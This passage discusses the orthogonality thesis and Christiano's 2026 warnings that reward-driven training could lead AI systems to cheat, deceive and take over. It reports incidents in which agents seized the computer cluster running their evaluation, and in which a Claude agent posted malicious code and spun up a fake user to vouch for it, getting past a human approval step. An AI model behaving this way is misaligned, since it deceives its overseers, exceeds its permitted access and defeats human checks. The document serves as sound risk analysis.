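If the orthogonality thesis turned out to be false, that wouldn't necessarily reassure someone who fears AI, because the thesis could fail if capable AIs can't have good goals as well as if they can't have dangerous ones. This is why Christiano, in the comments on Yudkowsky's article, expected most plausible failures to be bad news.

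He gave an example in which AIs that simply want to expand their influence have a basic advantage. He imagined a powerful agent with many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading within the agent whether or not this serves its overall goal. An agent that cares about people must work constantly to keep these processes in check. One with simpler values might save that effort by letting competition among the processes reshape its character. If the saving were large enough, the most capable agents would all have these simpler values.

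In another example, an AI that retrains part of itself has to check whether the new part serves its goal. This is fairly easy if the goal is a high sensor reading, and much harder if it is human welfare. Yudkowsky reports that Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that powerful AIs can stably hold only some goals, perhaps none of them friendly to humans. If the goals that lasted were all about sensors or rewards, the AIs would have the incentive Cohen describes to take control of the signal and keep people away from it.

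Some failures of these claims would be good news, such as a discovery that every sufficiently capable AI comes to value all sapient life. Christiano thought this kind of inevitability wasn't really plausible. Yudkowsky knew of nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments who expected it, although Bentham's Bulldog has since defended a similar view.

### A warning about what training rewards

Christiano's public warnings in 2026 rely on evidence about training, not on the range of possible goals. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. In a statement quoted in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), he said that reinforcement learning teaches models to get as much reward as possible, which could lead them to undermine human control, seek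 power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

He developed the argument in three lectures in Toronto that November. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way, the chance would be "something like a coin flip". According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), he argues that training produces models whose goal is to get high scores, and that they will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

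In one incident, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Wiblin reports Christiano's view that an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course, except that the agents would also treat humans as obstacles and try to take over completely. Agents could plausibly treat people as obstacles. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts another of his examples, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When the agent needed a human's approval, it created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code.

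These incidents support the second and fourth premises more directly than any thought experiment about paperclips. In them, systems trained with current methods took control of computers and deceived people while pursuing an assigned task. They are weaker evidence about final goals, for the same reason that cheating on tests is. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He says that any figure for the risk is a subjective opinion.

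The goal in this warning is a high score, which designs like AIXI show to be compatible with intelligence, so a proof that no intelligent machine could want paperclips would not answer it. Better grading would help, since models would have fewer chances to score well by cheating. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects such improvements to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting us control a superintelligence.
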